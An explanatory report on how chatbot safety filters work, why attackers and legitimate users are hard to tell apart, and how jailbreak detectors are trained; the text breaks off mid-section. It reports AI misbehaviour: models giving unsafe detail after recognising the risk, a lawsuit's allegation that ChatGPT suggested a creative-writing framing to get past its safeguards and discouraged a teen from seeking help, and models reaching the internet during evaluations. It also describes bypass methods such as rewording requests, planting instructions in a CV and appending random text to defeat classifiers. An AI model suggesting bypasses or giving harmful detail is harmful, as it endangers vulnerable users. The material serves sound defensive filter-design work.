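# Telling attempts to bypass chatbot safety filters from normal use, and what the difficulty means for filter design

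## What a chatbot safety filter does and what counts as bypassing it

A chatbot safety filter is any mechanism that stops, changes or flags an exchange between a person and a chatbot because of its content. Companies use filters to keep their chatbots from helping with weapons, fraud, child abuse and similar harms, and they usually run several at once. A user bypasses a filter by getting output that the developer wanted the filter to stop. People commonly call a deliberate bypass a jailbreak. Filters are hard to build because people who want forbidden material often write like everyone else, and many ordinary users write about topics that reasonably raise suspicion.

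Attempts to make chatbots produce offensive content predate ChatGPT. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for 18- to 24-year-olds, on Twitter. Users provoked it into racist posts and Holocaust denial, and Microsoft took it down within 24 hours and apologised, as the BBC reported in *Tay* (2016). OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months users were collecting and sharing ways around its refusals. *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) described a website where visitors could submit bypass prompts, try other people's and vote on which worked. The word "jailbreak" came from owners of iPhones and similar devices who bypassed the devices' restrictions to add their own apps. OpenAI told Metz that it welcomed people who pushed the limits of its models, but that it would warn, suspend or ban those who kept breaking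 its rules.

In June 2026, the US government responded to a reported jailbreak by ordering Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all customers. The company called the flaw "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A universal jailbreak is one that works across many separate requests.

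### Where a filter can act

Suppose a user has locked herself out of her garden shed and asks a chatbot how to pick the lock, but the developer has prohibited lock-picking lessons. (ChatGPT declined that question in 2023, when Metz was writing.) The developer has four chances to stop her.

The earliest check is on the prompt. A classifier, which is either a separate model or a small component that reads the chatbot's internal state, scores the text as allowed or not. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes how this works in Azure OpenAI, a service businesses use to build on OpenAI's models. Classifiers sort text into four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and grade its severity as safe, low, medium or high. If the filter is set to block a prompt's category and grade, the user gets an error message instead of an answer. The shed question would presumably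 pass because it fits none of the four categories, and a filter catches only what somebody has thought to define. Azure also offers an optional yes-or-no classifier for jailbreak attempts. This is a separate test because a user can ask for something harmful in plain words, or use a known trick to ask for something innocent.

If the prompt passes, the chatbot itself may refuse, because developers train their models to decline harmful requests. This refusal training is probably the filter that most users have met. A developer can also change the answer instead of blocking it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that when a classifier flags a possible attempt to produce something such as spam or malware, the company can add instructions to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with the conversation. Anthropic stops the response entirely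 only in "a narrow set of cases".

If the model answers and writes out the steps, a further classifier can check the response, either alone or together with the conversation that led to it. The second kind is called an exchange classifier. Microsoft's filter can normally withhold the whole reply if the service waits until it is complete before sending it. If the service streams the reply instead, the user receives each segment as the model finishes it, and the stream stops only when the filter detects something. By then she may have read half the instructions. If the filtering system is down or too slow, Azure lets the request through unfiltered and leaves an error notice for the customer's developers. A harmful answer in a log therefore does not prove that anybody bypassed a filter, because the filter may not have been running.

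The last safeguard is review after the chatbot has answered, which cannot retract the answer but can affect what happens next. Authorised Microsoft employees may read flagged content and confirm or correct its classification. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries together to find conduct that looks wrong only in aggregate, such as an automated influence campaign. Anthropic can then warn the account holder or, in severe cases, close the account.

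Four layers provide less protection than one might expect. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes classifiers of this kind as supplementary assurance, because attackers can target them too and because their failures may correlate with those of the model they monitor. An input that causes the chatbot to fail may well cause the classifier to fail too.

### Three kinds of user

NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's primary user that is "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". Including intention in the definition is awkward for filter designers, because a log records text rather than intent, and a dangerous recipe does the same harm whether or not the user tricked the chatbot into giving it. "Bypass" is broader and covers any case in which restricted output gets past the filter, intended or not. A failed attempt is not a bypass, though it may be worth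 flagging.

Whether a prompt counts as a bypass also depends on what the developer wanted to stop. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Metz that he had used a jailbreak prompt to make ChatGPT predict the winner of a college basketball tournament after it had resisted. Riedl used the same method as someone breaking the rules, but if OpenAI never wanted to forbid basketball forecasts, he only got round a mistaken refusal.

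Unlike Riedl, many people may jailbreak a chatbot without being aware of it. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) therefore asked people whether a chatbot had ever refused them a task, whether they had then tried to get the answer anyway, and if so, why. They screened a representative sample of 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024 and analysed the answers of 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week. About a quarter of these regular users had tried to get past a refusal, often out of curiosity, for fun or because they wanted the information. These are self-reports about the chatbots of 2024, and they count attempts rather than successes, but they suggest that trying to jailbreak a chatbot is not limited to a few experts.

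Consider what the different users leave behind. One sets out to defeat the filter, perhaps to do harm and perhaps to see whether it can be done. Another gets past it without trying: the owner of the shed happens to word her question in a way that the classifier misses, and she never learns that there was a rule. (If the chatbot refuses at first and she asks again, explaining that the shed is hers, Grosse and Ebert would count her in their quarter. She would probably say that she had cleared up a misunderstanding.)

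Authorised testers attack the filter with the developer's permission to find its weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. Anthropic has outside specialists in terrorism, radicalisation, child safety and mental health probe its policies with challenging prompts, and it runs a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting flaws. A tester's messages can be as hostile as an attacker's, and the agreement that makes them legitimate is not part of the conversation. In the early days, the line between authorised and unauthorised testing was unclear even on paper. Metz reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in 2023 that "democratized red teaming" was one reason for releasing the models, which a user could fairly have taken as an invitation to test them.

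All three can leave much the same text in a log, and simple measures of the text do not distinguish them. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) applied a broad set of complexity measures to real conversations and found that jailbreaks were not significantly more complex than ordinary ones. The largest differences were between datasets from the same population of users. The paper treats this as good news because users seem to have reached a limit in how complex their jailbreaks get, and safety mechanisms can keep up with them. But it also makes the cases harder to tell apart, since an elaborate prompt is a poor sign of bad faith. The result covers only complexity, so jailbreaks may still differ from ordinary conversations in topic and wording.

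### Prompt injection

In each of these cases the person who types the message is the person who gets the output. Prompt injection is a different problem, in which text from a third party misleads the model. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate has hidden an instruction in his CV to approve him for interview, and the model follows it. This works because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data, and predicts what comes next from all the text in the prompt.

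The recruiter has done nothing wrong. NIST observes that the primary user is the victim in many such attacks, so a developer who closed the user's account would punish the wrong person. Microsoft accordingly lists attacks by the user and attacks hidden in documents as separate categories for its filters.

The term "prompt injection" has no settled meaning, which makes writing about filters confusing. It dates from 2022, and by March 2024 Willison (2024) was complaining that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking. Yet OWASP, a software security organisation, lists jailbreaking under prompt injection in its 2025 list of risks, as the programming site Real Python points out. NIST uses "direct injection" when the instructions come from the user and "indirect injection" when they come from someone else. The narrow sense, which covers only third-party text, is more useful for filter design because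 it separates users' conduct from attacks on users.

### How a filter goes wrong

A filter acts when a classifier's score is above a threshold that somebody has set. Any threshold will produce some wrong decisions. The table shows 1,000 invented conversations, of which 10 are actually harmful.

| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 (false negatives) | 10 |
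| Legitimate | 32 (false positives) | 958 | 990 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

A false negative is a harmful exchange that the filter misses, and a false positive is a legitimate one that it flags. The base rate is the share of all exchanges that are harmful, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful, here 8 out of 40, or 20%.

This is a reasonably good filter that catches eight in ten harmful conversations and flags only about 3% of legitimate ones. Yet four of every five people it flags have done nothing wrong, because legitimate conversations are so much more numerous. Overall accuracy doesn't show this problem. The filter judged 966 conversations correctly, while one that never flagged anything would have judged 990 correctly.

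Raising the threshold flags fewer legitimate conversations but misses more harmful ones. Suppose the higher threshold flags five harmful conversations and five legitimate ones. Precision rises to 50%, but half of the harmful conversations now get through. A developer may instead lower the threshold and accept a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the filter is set to block so that it misses fewer harmful ones.

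The base rate matters just as much, and it is largely outside the designer's control. If the original filter ran on a service where one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, it would still flag about 32 legitimate conversations in every 1,000, but on average it would catch less than one harmful one. Only about one flag in forty would be correct. Grosse and Ebert's figure of a quarter can't be used to estimate the base rate, because it is the share of people who had ever tried to get past a refusal, for whatever reason. Someone who did so once for fun may also have had hundreds of ordinary conversations.

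### The designer's decisions

Someone who builds a filter has to settle the following, roughly in this order, because the early choices limit the later ones.

1. What should the filter block? The hard cases are dual-use requests, whose answers serve both legitimate and harmful ends. The question about the lock is one of them.
2. Which conversations should it learn from, and who labels them? The table takes for granted that somebody could tell the 10 harmful conversations from the other 990.
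3. What should the classifier read: the prompt, the response, or the whole exchange?
4. How much can the developer leave to the chatbot itself? Besides training it to refuse, a developer can use self-assessment, which means asking the chatbot right after it replies to judge whether the conversation was harmful.
5. Where should the threshold lie, and how will anyone measure the errors on either side of it?
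6. What should follow a flag? Refusal is one option. Another is a fallback, in which the service sends the request to a less capable model.
7. What evidence from outside the conversation should count? The history of an account, a verified identity or a human reviewer may separate a tester from an attacker when their messages do not.

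## Why the wording of a request does not show the user's purpose

A designer deciding what to block will probably start from the people she wants to stop, and write a rule against helping burglars, say. But the filter sees text, and burglars write ordinary text. Imagine that 1,000 people send a chatbot exactly the same question about opening a padlock. Of these, 999 are locked out of something they own and one is planning a break-in. A filter that sees only those words has no basis for treating any of the 1,000 differently. If it lets the question through, it makes one error. If it blocks the question, it makes 999. (It could also block at random. Blocking half of the messages would produce about 500 errors and would stop the burglar half the time.)

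More training data or a better classifier would not help here, because nothing in the text distinguishes the one from the 999. The designer can only choose which error to make, based on how much harm each would do.

### How much harmful and legitimate prompts overlap

In practice, users rarely all send the same words. Burglars and owners may phrase their questions somewhat differently on average, and a filter can use the difference. The total variation distance is a standard measure from probability theory of how large such a difference is. It compares each possible prompt's share of all harmful prompts with its share of all legitimate ones, and adds up the differences for the prompts that have a larger share among the harmful ones. The result is 0 if both groups send the same prompts in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no prompt in common.

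Here is an invented case with only three possible prompts.

| Prompt | Share of owners' prompts | Share of burglars' prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm locked out of my shed. What can I do?" | 60% | 40% | −20 points |
| "How does a padlock work?" | 30% | 20% | −10 points |
| "How do I open a padlock quietly?" | 10% | 40% | +30 points |

Only the question about opening a padlock quietly is more common among burglars, so the distance is 30 points, or 0.3.

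A filter that flags just that question catches 40% of the burglars' prompts and 10% of the owners', a gap of 30 points. Flagging either of the other questions as well would narrow the gap, because each is more common among owners. No other choice does better, and the same reasoning works for a list of any length. Call the share of harmful prompts that a filter flags its detection rate, and the share of legitimate prompts that it flags its false-positive rate. Then for every filter that sees only the prompt:

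detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance

Changing the threshold does not avoid this bound, because the threshold only determines which prompts on the list the filter flags. Flagging at random does not avoid it either, because that amounts to switching between filters that are each subject to the bound.

The limit matters most when false positives have to be rare. At a distance of 0.3 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a filter can detect at most 30.1% of harmful prompts. If 10 in every 1,000 conversations are harmful, as in the previous section's invented example, such a filter would catch about three and wrongly flag about one legitimate conversation. Someone who reviewed only the flagged conversations would find most of the flags correct and would not see the roughly seven harmful conversations that got through.

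Many filters will fall far short of that 30% ceiling. The padlock filter would have to flag the question about opening a padlock quietly only one time in 100 to cut its false-positive rate from 10% to 0.1%, and it would then catch 0.4% of the burglars' prompts. A filter can get close to 30% only if nearly a third of harmful prompts use words that legitimate users hardly ever write.

The bound also shows how different harmful and legitimate conversations must be for a filter to perform as claimed. The filter in the previous section's table caught 80% of harmful conversations and flagged about 3% of legitimate ones, which is possible only if the two groups differ by at least 0.77.

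Nobody can measure the distance for a real service, because that would require knowing what each user wanted. But the bound helps a designer decide where to look for improvement. If a filter receives more than the prompt, the same calculation applies to everything it receives, and the extra information can raise the distance but never lower it. Later messages and the account's history may therefore help. The chatbot's first reply does not raise the distance if the chatbot works from the prompt alone, because two people who send the same prompt have the same chance of getting any particular reply. That reply may give an exchange classifier a lot of information about what the chatbot is giving away, but no further information about why the user asked.

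### What imitation does to the distance

Harmful users can shrink the distance because they choose what they write. If half of the burglars start asking the same questions as owners, in the same proportions, the distance falls from 0.3 to 0.15. With the false positive rate still at 0.1%, the best possible detection rate falls to 15.1%. If all of the burglars do this, the distance falls to zero, and the filter can do no better than it would with 1,000 identical messages.

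Legitimate users have little reason to avoid wording that looks suspicious. A shed owner may not know that "quietly" looks bad, and may have used it because a baby is asleep. A crime novelist may know how it looks and ask anyway because she needs that detail for her chapter.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) warns that sophisticated actors can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. It cites the 2026 threat assessment in which the US intelligence community judged that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Anthropic describes no particular attempt, so the warning is a reason for caution and does not show how often anyone tries this. The disguise still takes little effort, because it consists of asking what a researcher would ask.

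### Judging the answer instead of the person

The bound limits how well a filter can infer a user's purpose, but a filter can instead classify an answer by what it would enable a reader to do. Instructions for opening a padlock are the same whoever reads them, and a classifier can detect them in the text.

This approach resolves the problem of the 1,000 identical messages. They would all get the same answer, so the filter should treat them all the same way. If the designer decides that the instructions add little to what a burglar can do with bolt cutters, the filter is working as intended when it lets everyone have the instructions, including the burglar.

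The approach also limits what someone can gain by imitating legitimate users, because he gets only the help they would get. The burglar can pass as an owner while he asks about the padlock. But asking which houses in the street are empty at night would give him away, because people who are locked out of their sheds do not need to know that. If his plan depends on something that no legitimate user wants, he has to ask for it openly or do without the chatbot's help.

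A designer should therefore write the rule about what an answer contains, not about whether the user is a burglar. People who label examples can check whether an answer breaks such a rule, and a classifier can in principle learn it. But if the developer decides to withhold padlock instructions, the 999 owners are still locked out. In that case the filter has applied its policy correctly, so any mistake is in the policy.

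A filter that judges the chatbot's answers is least effective when a harmful user needs only what legitimate users also need. A harmful user might also ask several ordinary questions and combine the answers, which the filter is likely to miss if it judges each answer separately.

### Live vaccines and snake venom

Many requests in biology could come from either a legitimate researcher or someone who intends harm. Anthropic points out that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A vaccine laboratory and someone who wants to spread a disease could both ask for help growing the pathogen. Judging the answer does not show which of them asked, because both want the same answer.

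Anthropic launched its model Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier flags a request, the service sends it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. The same person can therefore use the same words and get an answer from Opus 5 that Fable 5 is not allowed to give. This difference makes sense only if the restriction is based on what the answer could enable, which depends on the model that writes it. Anthropic's tests suggested that Fable 5 could give malicious users abilities they could not find anywhere else.

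On 7 August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the block. It consulted experts, rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier. In its own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 now answers many more everyday questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology, and it gives healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

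The update shows fairly well what a filter can achieve by judging content. A question about a blood test and a request to design a molecule call for different answers, and a classifier can learn to tell them apart. Most of the original fallbacks came from a rule that Anthropic deliberately made much too broad so that it could release the model for other work while it refined the filter. Judging content more accurately could remove those fallbacks, but it could not unblock vaccine research without also unblocking anyone who asks like a vaccine researcher. For those requests, Anthropic plans to rely on trusted access, which uses evidence about who is asking.

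The 85% figure counts fallbacks, which a filter can also reduce by missing more of the requests it is meant to catch. Anthropic reports checking that the new classifier still generally responds to harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no detection rate from before or after the change. Outsiders can therefore see the benefit to ordinary users but can't verify whether detection got worse.

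### When the same task comes with different purposes

A chatbot can adjust its help to the request instead of answering in full or blocking it. It might explain how a type of fraud works to someone training bank staff, but give a more guarded answer when the purpose is unclear. OpenAI has trained models to do something like this, which it calls safe completion. The results are hard to judge because harmful test prompts often differ from harmless ones in ways besides harmfulness. If the harmful prompts are also more technical, a chatbot can score well by giving guarded answers to technical questions.

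In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that problem by matching the prompts. Their test set, published that July, covers 115 tasks in fields such as fraud, privacy, computer intrusion and dangerous substances. Each task has a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version, written to be equally specific and complex. The dual-use version also has four paraphrases, for a total of 805 prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them, and four computer science students reviewed the result.

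The researchers ran the prompts on 20 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet then graded every response for helpfulness and harm. The researchers combined these grades into a score from 0 to 1, with any unsafe response scoring 0 however helpful it was. GPT-5.4 did best, averaging 0.56, and the mean for all models was 0.42. The malicious prompts lower these averages, because a safe answer to them can often offer little help. On the dual-use prompts alone, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.63 and the mean for all models was 0.48.

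The models lost most of their marks by giving answers that the grader judged unsafe, and excessive caution explains little of the shortfall. The models hardly ever refused a dual-use prompt outright. When a model's answers to the benign and dual-use versions were both safe, the dual-use answer scored only 0.04 lower.

Uppaal and colleagues also counted how often a model stayed safe on all three versions of a task, which is harder than staying safe on most individual prompts. GPT-5.4 was more consistent within tasks than Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, although their average safety was similar. Across the models, consistency was highest for requests that openly asked for a plan or procedure. It was much lower for requests to explain something or find a fault, where the dangerous part of an answer may be a mechanism or a diagnosis. A designer who looks mainly for step-by-step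 instructions would miss some of these dangerous answers.

Nor was it enough for a model to stay general. The researchers sorted the answers to dual-use prompts by the kind of help they gave:

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| General discussion of the original topic | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | more than half | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 22% | 52% |

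The general answers left out the procedure but often revealed how something works or where it is weak. Answers that turned the request into a safer task and helped with that failed much less often. The table does not prove that the kind of answer caused the difference, because the models determined which kind each request got. They may have given general answers when a request was especially risky, which would make those answers look worse than they are.

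Uppaal and colleagues compared each model's responses to five wordings of the same dual-use request, all with the same meaning and ambiguity. On average, a model was safe on all five wordings for 53.24% of requests and unsafe on all five for 21.39%. For the other 25.37%, its safety changed with the wording. Someone who tried all five would therefore have received at least one unsafe answer to almost half of the requests. They could do this without a jailbreak technique by rewording the request, which people also do when they think the chatbot has misunderstood them.

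Some of that instability may have nothing to do with wording. The researchers ran many of the models at their default settings, under which a chatbot can give different replies to the same prompt. This does not make the developer's job easier, because a user may succeed by sending the same question twice.

Models gave unsafe answers for at least two reasons. The researchers took each dual-use prompt that had led to an unsafe answer, showed it to the model again without that answer, and asked how one ought to respond. In some cases the model recommended an unrestricted answer, so it had apparently not identified the risk. In others it recommended limits or a refusal, although its original answer had done neither. GPT-5.4 more often identified the risk and gave unsafe detail anyway. Better instructions about which requests are risky would probably do little to prevent that kind of failure.

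These are invented, single-message requests, and real users may phrase things differently or reveal more over a longer conversation. The grading is also least certain for dual-use prompts, where it matters most. In a sample of one model's answers, Sonnet's harm scores for these prompts differed from human raters' scores by 0.78 points on average on a scale from 0 to 3, while human raters differed from one another by 0.56. So the broad pattern is more trustworthy than small gaps between models.

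A high score should also not be read as protection against bypass, because the test's writers made the user's purpose visible in the wording. The ideal chatbot helps fully with the benign version of a request and holds back on the malicious one, but a real attacker can send the benign version. The grader also checked answers to benign prompts for harm, which offers some protection, but a helpful answer to a dual-use request also helps a user who lies about their purpose. Consistency across the three versions is still worth having, because it mostly benefits honest users and also stops those who state their bad intentions.

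### The dispute in Raine v. OpenAI

People who write test prompts know the purpose they gave each one. Outside a test, even a full record of the conversation may not show the user's purpose. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. The two sides disagree about whether he bypassed the chatbot's safeguards or used it as OpenAI had designed it to be used.

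In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit over a 16-year-old's suicide, OpenAI blamed misuse of ChatGPT. The company argued that he should not have used ChatGPT without a parent's consent or bypassed its protective measures (Davies, 2025). The filing also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times (Claims Journal, 2025). It said that he had told the chatbot of suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it, and that his full chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused his death.

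The family's lawyers describe the same conversations as ordinary use. Jay Edelson, who represents the parents, objected that OpenAI was accusing the boy of breaking its terms by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced the chatbot's outright refusal to discuss self-harm with an instruction to stay in the conversation, while also telling it not to encourage or enable self-harm. The complaint also alleges that in February 2025 the company removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that the boy got past the safeguards by presenting his requests as creative work, and that the chatbot itself had suggested this to him.

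OpenAI also objected, in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), that the original complaint quoted only parts of the chats and left out context. It submitted the transcripts to the court under seal, and added in December that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed. The case has since joined a larger group listed in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). In August 2026 the judge appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). This report treats both sides' accounts as claims, not established facts.

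Part of the disagreement is about what the safeguards were for. If OpenAI meant ChatGPT to withhold certain answers and the boy received them, that was a bypass in the broad sense, whether or not he intended one and whoever suggested the wording, but this would not put him at fault or clear OpenAI. If the rules in force allowed those answers, as the family's account suggests, there was less for him to bypass. A transcript can show what he wrote and what the chatbot replied, but not what OpenAI had intended. It also may not show whether a boy who accepted the chatbot's own suggestion thought he was deceiving anyone.

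A filter has to act on a request before any court could rule on the user's purpose. Novelists describe their work to chatbots every day, so claiming a creative purpose is weak evidence of bad faith. It is also weak evidence that the request is safe to answer, since someone who gives a false reason for asking about suicide may need more protection than someone who gives a true one. A filter that withheld dangerous detail regardless of the stated purpose would not need to determine whether that purpose was true.

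That would not address everything the family alleges. According to Davies, chat logs in the lawsuit showed ChatGPT discouraging the teenager from seeking mental health help. Such a reply can do harm without containing dangerous information, and a filter may detect the harm only if it also checks the user's earlier messages.

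## Collecting and labelling examples from real users

A developer who has decided to withhold instructions for opening padlocks still needs examples of those instructions, and of requests for them, to train a classifier. Staff can make up the examples or have a model generate them from written rules. This takes little effort, and whoever ordered the examples knows which ones should count as harmful. But an invented set leaves out cases that nobody thought of. Its harmless questions will probably not include one from a shed owner who asks how to open a padlock "quietly" because a baby is asleep, and a classifier trained without questions like hers may treat the word as a sign of burglary.

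Conversations with the deployed chatbot include people like her at roughly their true frequency, as well as misuse that the developer did not expect. Since June 2026, Anthropic has used Claude's self-assessments to look for misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that these assessments revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified and helped the company improve its other classifiers.

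Even real cases of misuse can be unrepresentative. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and it used the lessons from them to strengthen its safeguards. The operations involve suspected state-sponsored groups, commercial spyware vendors and propaganda institutions, and Anthropic published them because they were the most notable and novel it had found. Training a classifier mainly on such cases would give it many examples of unusual attackers but few of people who ask a single dangerous question.

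### How earlier chatbot teams used people's conversations

Before ChatGPT, chatbot filters mostly looked for offensive language. In *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021) paid crowdworkers to try to make chatbots say something offensive. The researchers labelled the conversations and trained a classifier on them. Chatbots protected by the classifier were safer than existing ones and about as engaging.

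Kim, Derakhshan and Harris (2024), in *Robust Safety Classifier Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, later tested the classifier by adding random text to the end of each test message. Its F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision with the detection rate, fell from 70.5 on the original messages to 47.2 on the altered ones. The crowdworkers had written messages for a chatbot to understand, so the classifier had presumably seen little such text. Kim and colleagues then trained classifiers about a fifth of its size on examples with random text added, and their F1 fell by at most 0.2 points.

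Unlike paid crowdworkers, members of the public may not want to help. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They built a benchmark that mixes chatbot users who give useful feedback with "trolls" who deliberately give bad feedback. Discounting suspicious users worked better than discounting suspicious examples across a variety of settings, and the results were similar on conversations from a deployed chatbot. This makes sense because one odd label may be a slip or an honest disagreement, but a user who labels insults as safe eight times out of ten is probably doing it on purpose.

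*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier. Very little of the company's production traffic was harmful, so labellers working through a random sample would have spent most of their time on harmless messages. The team therefore added to the random sample messages that the current classifier scored as probably harmful or was unsure about, had people label them, and retrained the classifier. This method, called active learning, found rare kinds of harmful content much more often than random selection did.

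OpenAI offers a moderation classifier to outside developers, and its test results have varied with the task. Kim and colleagues found it much weaker than the 2021 classifier on most of their test sets, possibly because it judged messages one at a time while the tests contained whole dialogues. A year later, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of detecting harmful responses in *JailbreaksOverTime* and chose OpenAI's classifier as the most accurate.

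Labelling has also become harder. Most crowdworkers can recognise an insult, but few could tell whether an answer about growing a virus would help someone make a weapon.

### Choosing conversations and deciding what they are

A developer who starts from live traffic has to choose which conversations labellers will read. A random sample is unbiased, but if one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, labellers who read 10,000 will find about ten. Most developers will therefore search for likely cases, using keywords, user reports or an existing classifier, which means they will miss any harmful conversations that the search doesn't pick up.

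In 2026 Anthropic searched its own test logs for cases in which its models had reached the internet during evaluations. The first scan missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. The company found them only while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for Claude to review. The new search found all four known incidents again, which is a useful check. But Claude would never have seen an incident that left none of those signs, and a developer who searches user conversations in two stages takes the same risk.

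Labellers then need a definition, and borrowed labels may follow a different one. Piet and colleagues started with 2,674 prompts labelled as jailbreaks in an earlier collection. They wanted only universal jailbreaks, which work with any harmful request attached, and just 938 qualified. The remaining 65% included role-play written for a single purpose, harmful requests made without any trick, and some harmless prompts. The earlier collection had not been built for training detectors, and a developer who used its labels unchanged might have ended up with a filter that treats long role-play as an attack.

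After labelling, the developer trains the classifier on older conversations and tests it on newer ones. If both sets covered the same dates, near-copies of the same popular jailbreak would appear in both and make the test too easy. If the detection rate keeps falling on newer conversations, people have probably changed how they write, and the classifier needs retraining on recent examples.

### Ten months of changing jailbreaks

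Piet and colleagues built their dataset to measure this change. It contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary prompts, each dated between February and December 2023. The ordinary prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

The researchers describe the whole dataset as real user interactions, which overstates how much of the jailbreak data came from real use. About 900 jailbreaks come from online communities such as Reddit and Discord. The other 3,000 are simulated from archived votes on JailbreakChat, a website for sharing bypass prompts. The researchers took 76 prompts from the site and drew ten for each day. Half of the time they favoured prompts with the most votes, as a novice might, and otherwise those gaining votes fastest, as an experienced user might. They also attached a harmful request to nearly every jailbreak. People wrote these prompts,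 but nobody knows how often anyone used them on a given day.

The researchers then trained a detector, based on a small Llama model from Meta, to decide whether a prompt was a jailbreak. They gave it human labels for the first month only. Without retraining, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

Paying people to label every prompt each week would be too expensive, so Piet and colleagues had the current detector label that week's prompts. They added these to the training set as if the labels were correct, trained a new detector on everything collected so far, and used it the following week. Over the whole period, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, self-labelling cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining every week on human labels did no better.

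This worked because universal jailbreaks changed slowly. A new one usually resembled the old ones enough for the current detector to label it correctly, and the next detector could then learn what was new about it. The simulation may have made this easier because it drew 3,000 examples from 76 prompts, so each prompt appeared about 40 times on average. The harmful and ordinary prompts also came from different sources, so the detector could have learned differences between the sources that are unrelated to jailbreaking.

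### When a detector learns from its own mistakes

If a jailbreak is too unfamiliar, the detector labels it harmless. The prompt then enters the training set with that label, and the next detector is likely to be more confident that similar prompts are harmless. Nothing in the procedure corrects the mistake, because the labels come from the detector that made it.

Piet and colleagues found signs of this when they made the conditions harder. The table gives detection rates at a false-positive rate of 1%.

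| Training | Never retrained | Retrained on its own labels | Retrained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of human labels, then weekly retraining | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week of human labels, then weekly retraining | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| One week of human labels, then monthly retraining | 98.0% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| One month of human labels, then weekly retraining of a small added component only | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

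In every row but the top one, the detector retrained on its own labels did slightly worse than one that was never updated. Some of these differences may be chance. The researchers repeated only their main experiment, where the figure for the detector without retraining had a margin of two percentage points either way. The result also depends on the threshold, because at a false-positive rate of 0.3% the detector in the second row improved from 95.5% to 97.3% when retrained on its own labels. The gap between training on its own labels and training on human ones is better evidence, since it appears in all three harder conditions.

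The researchers also tried to save money by retraining only on the prompts the detector was least certain about. Detection fell from 99.8% to 97.8% when they used half the data and to 96.8% when they used a tenth. OpenAI got good results in 2022 by choosing uncertain examples, but it had people label them. Here the detector itself labelled the prompts it was most likely to get wrong.

Self-labelling would be even riskier where jailbreaks are rare. About one prompt in six in this dataset is a jailbreak. A detector that catches 99.7% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary prompts would correctly label about 3,888 jailbreaks and mislabel only 20 ordinary prompts. In a million conversations of which 1,000 are jailbreaks, the same detector would correctly flag 997 and wrongly flag 999, so about half of the "jailbreaks" in the next training set would be ordinary conversations. A developer could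 use a stricter threshold for labelling than for blocking, or have people check the flagged conversations. Either is probably wise, because the success of self-labelling in a dataset with so many jailbreaks is weak evidence that it would work on a service where they are rare.

### Testing whether a prompt works as a jailbreak

Piet and colleagues' second method, active monitoring, looks for jailbreaks unlike any in the training data. It ignores how a prompt is written and tests what it does, in these steps:

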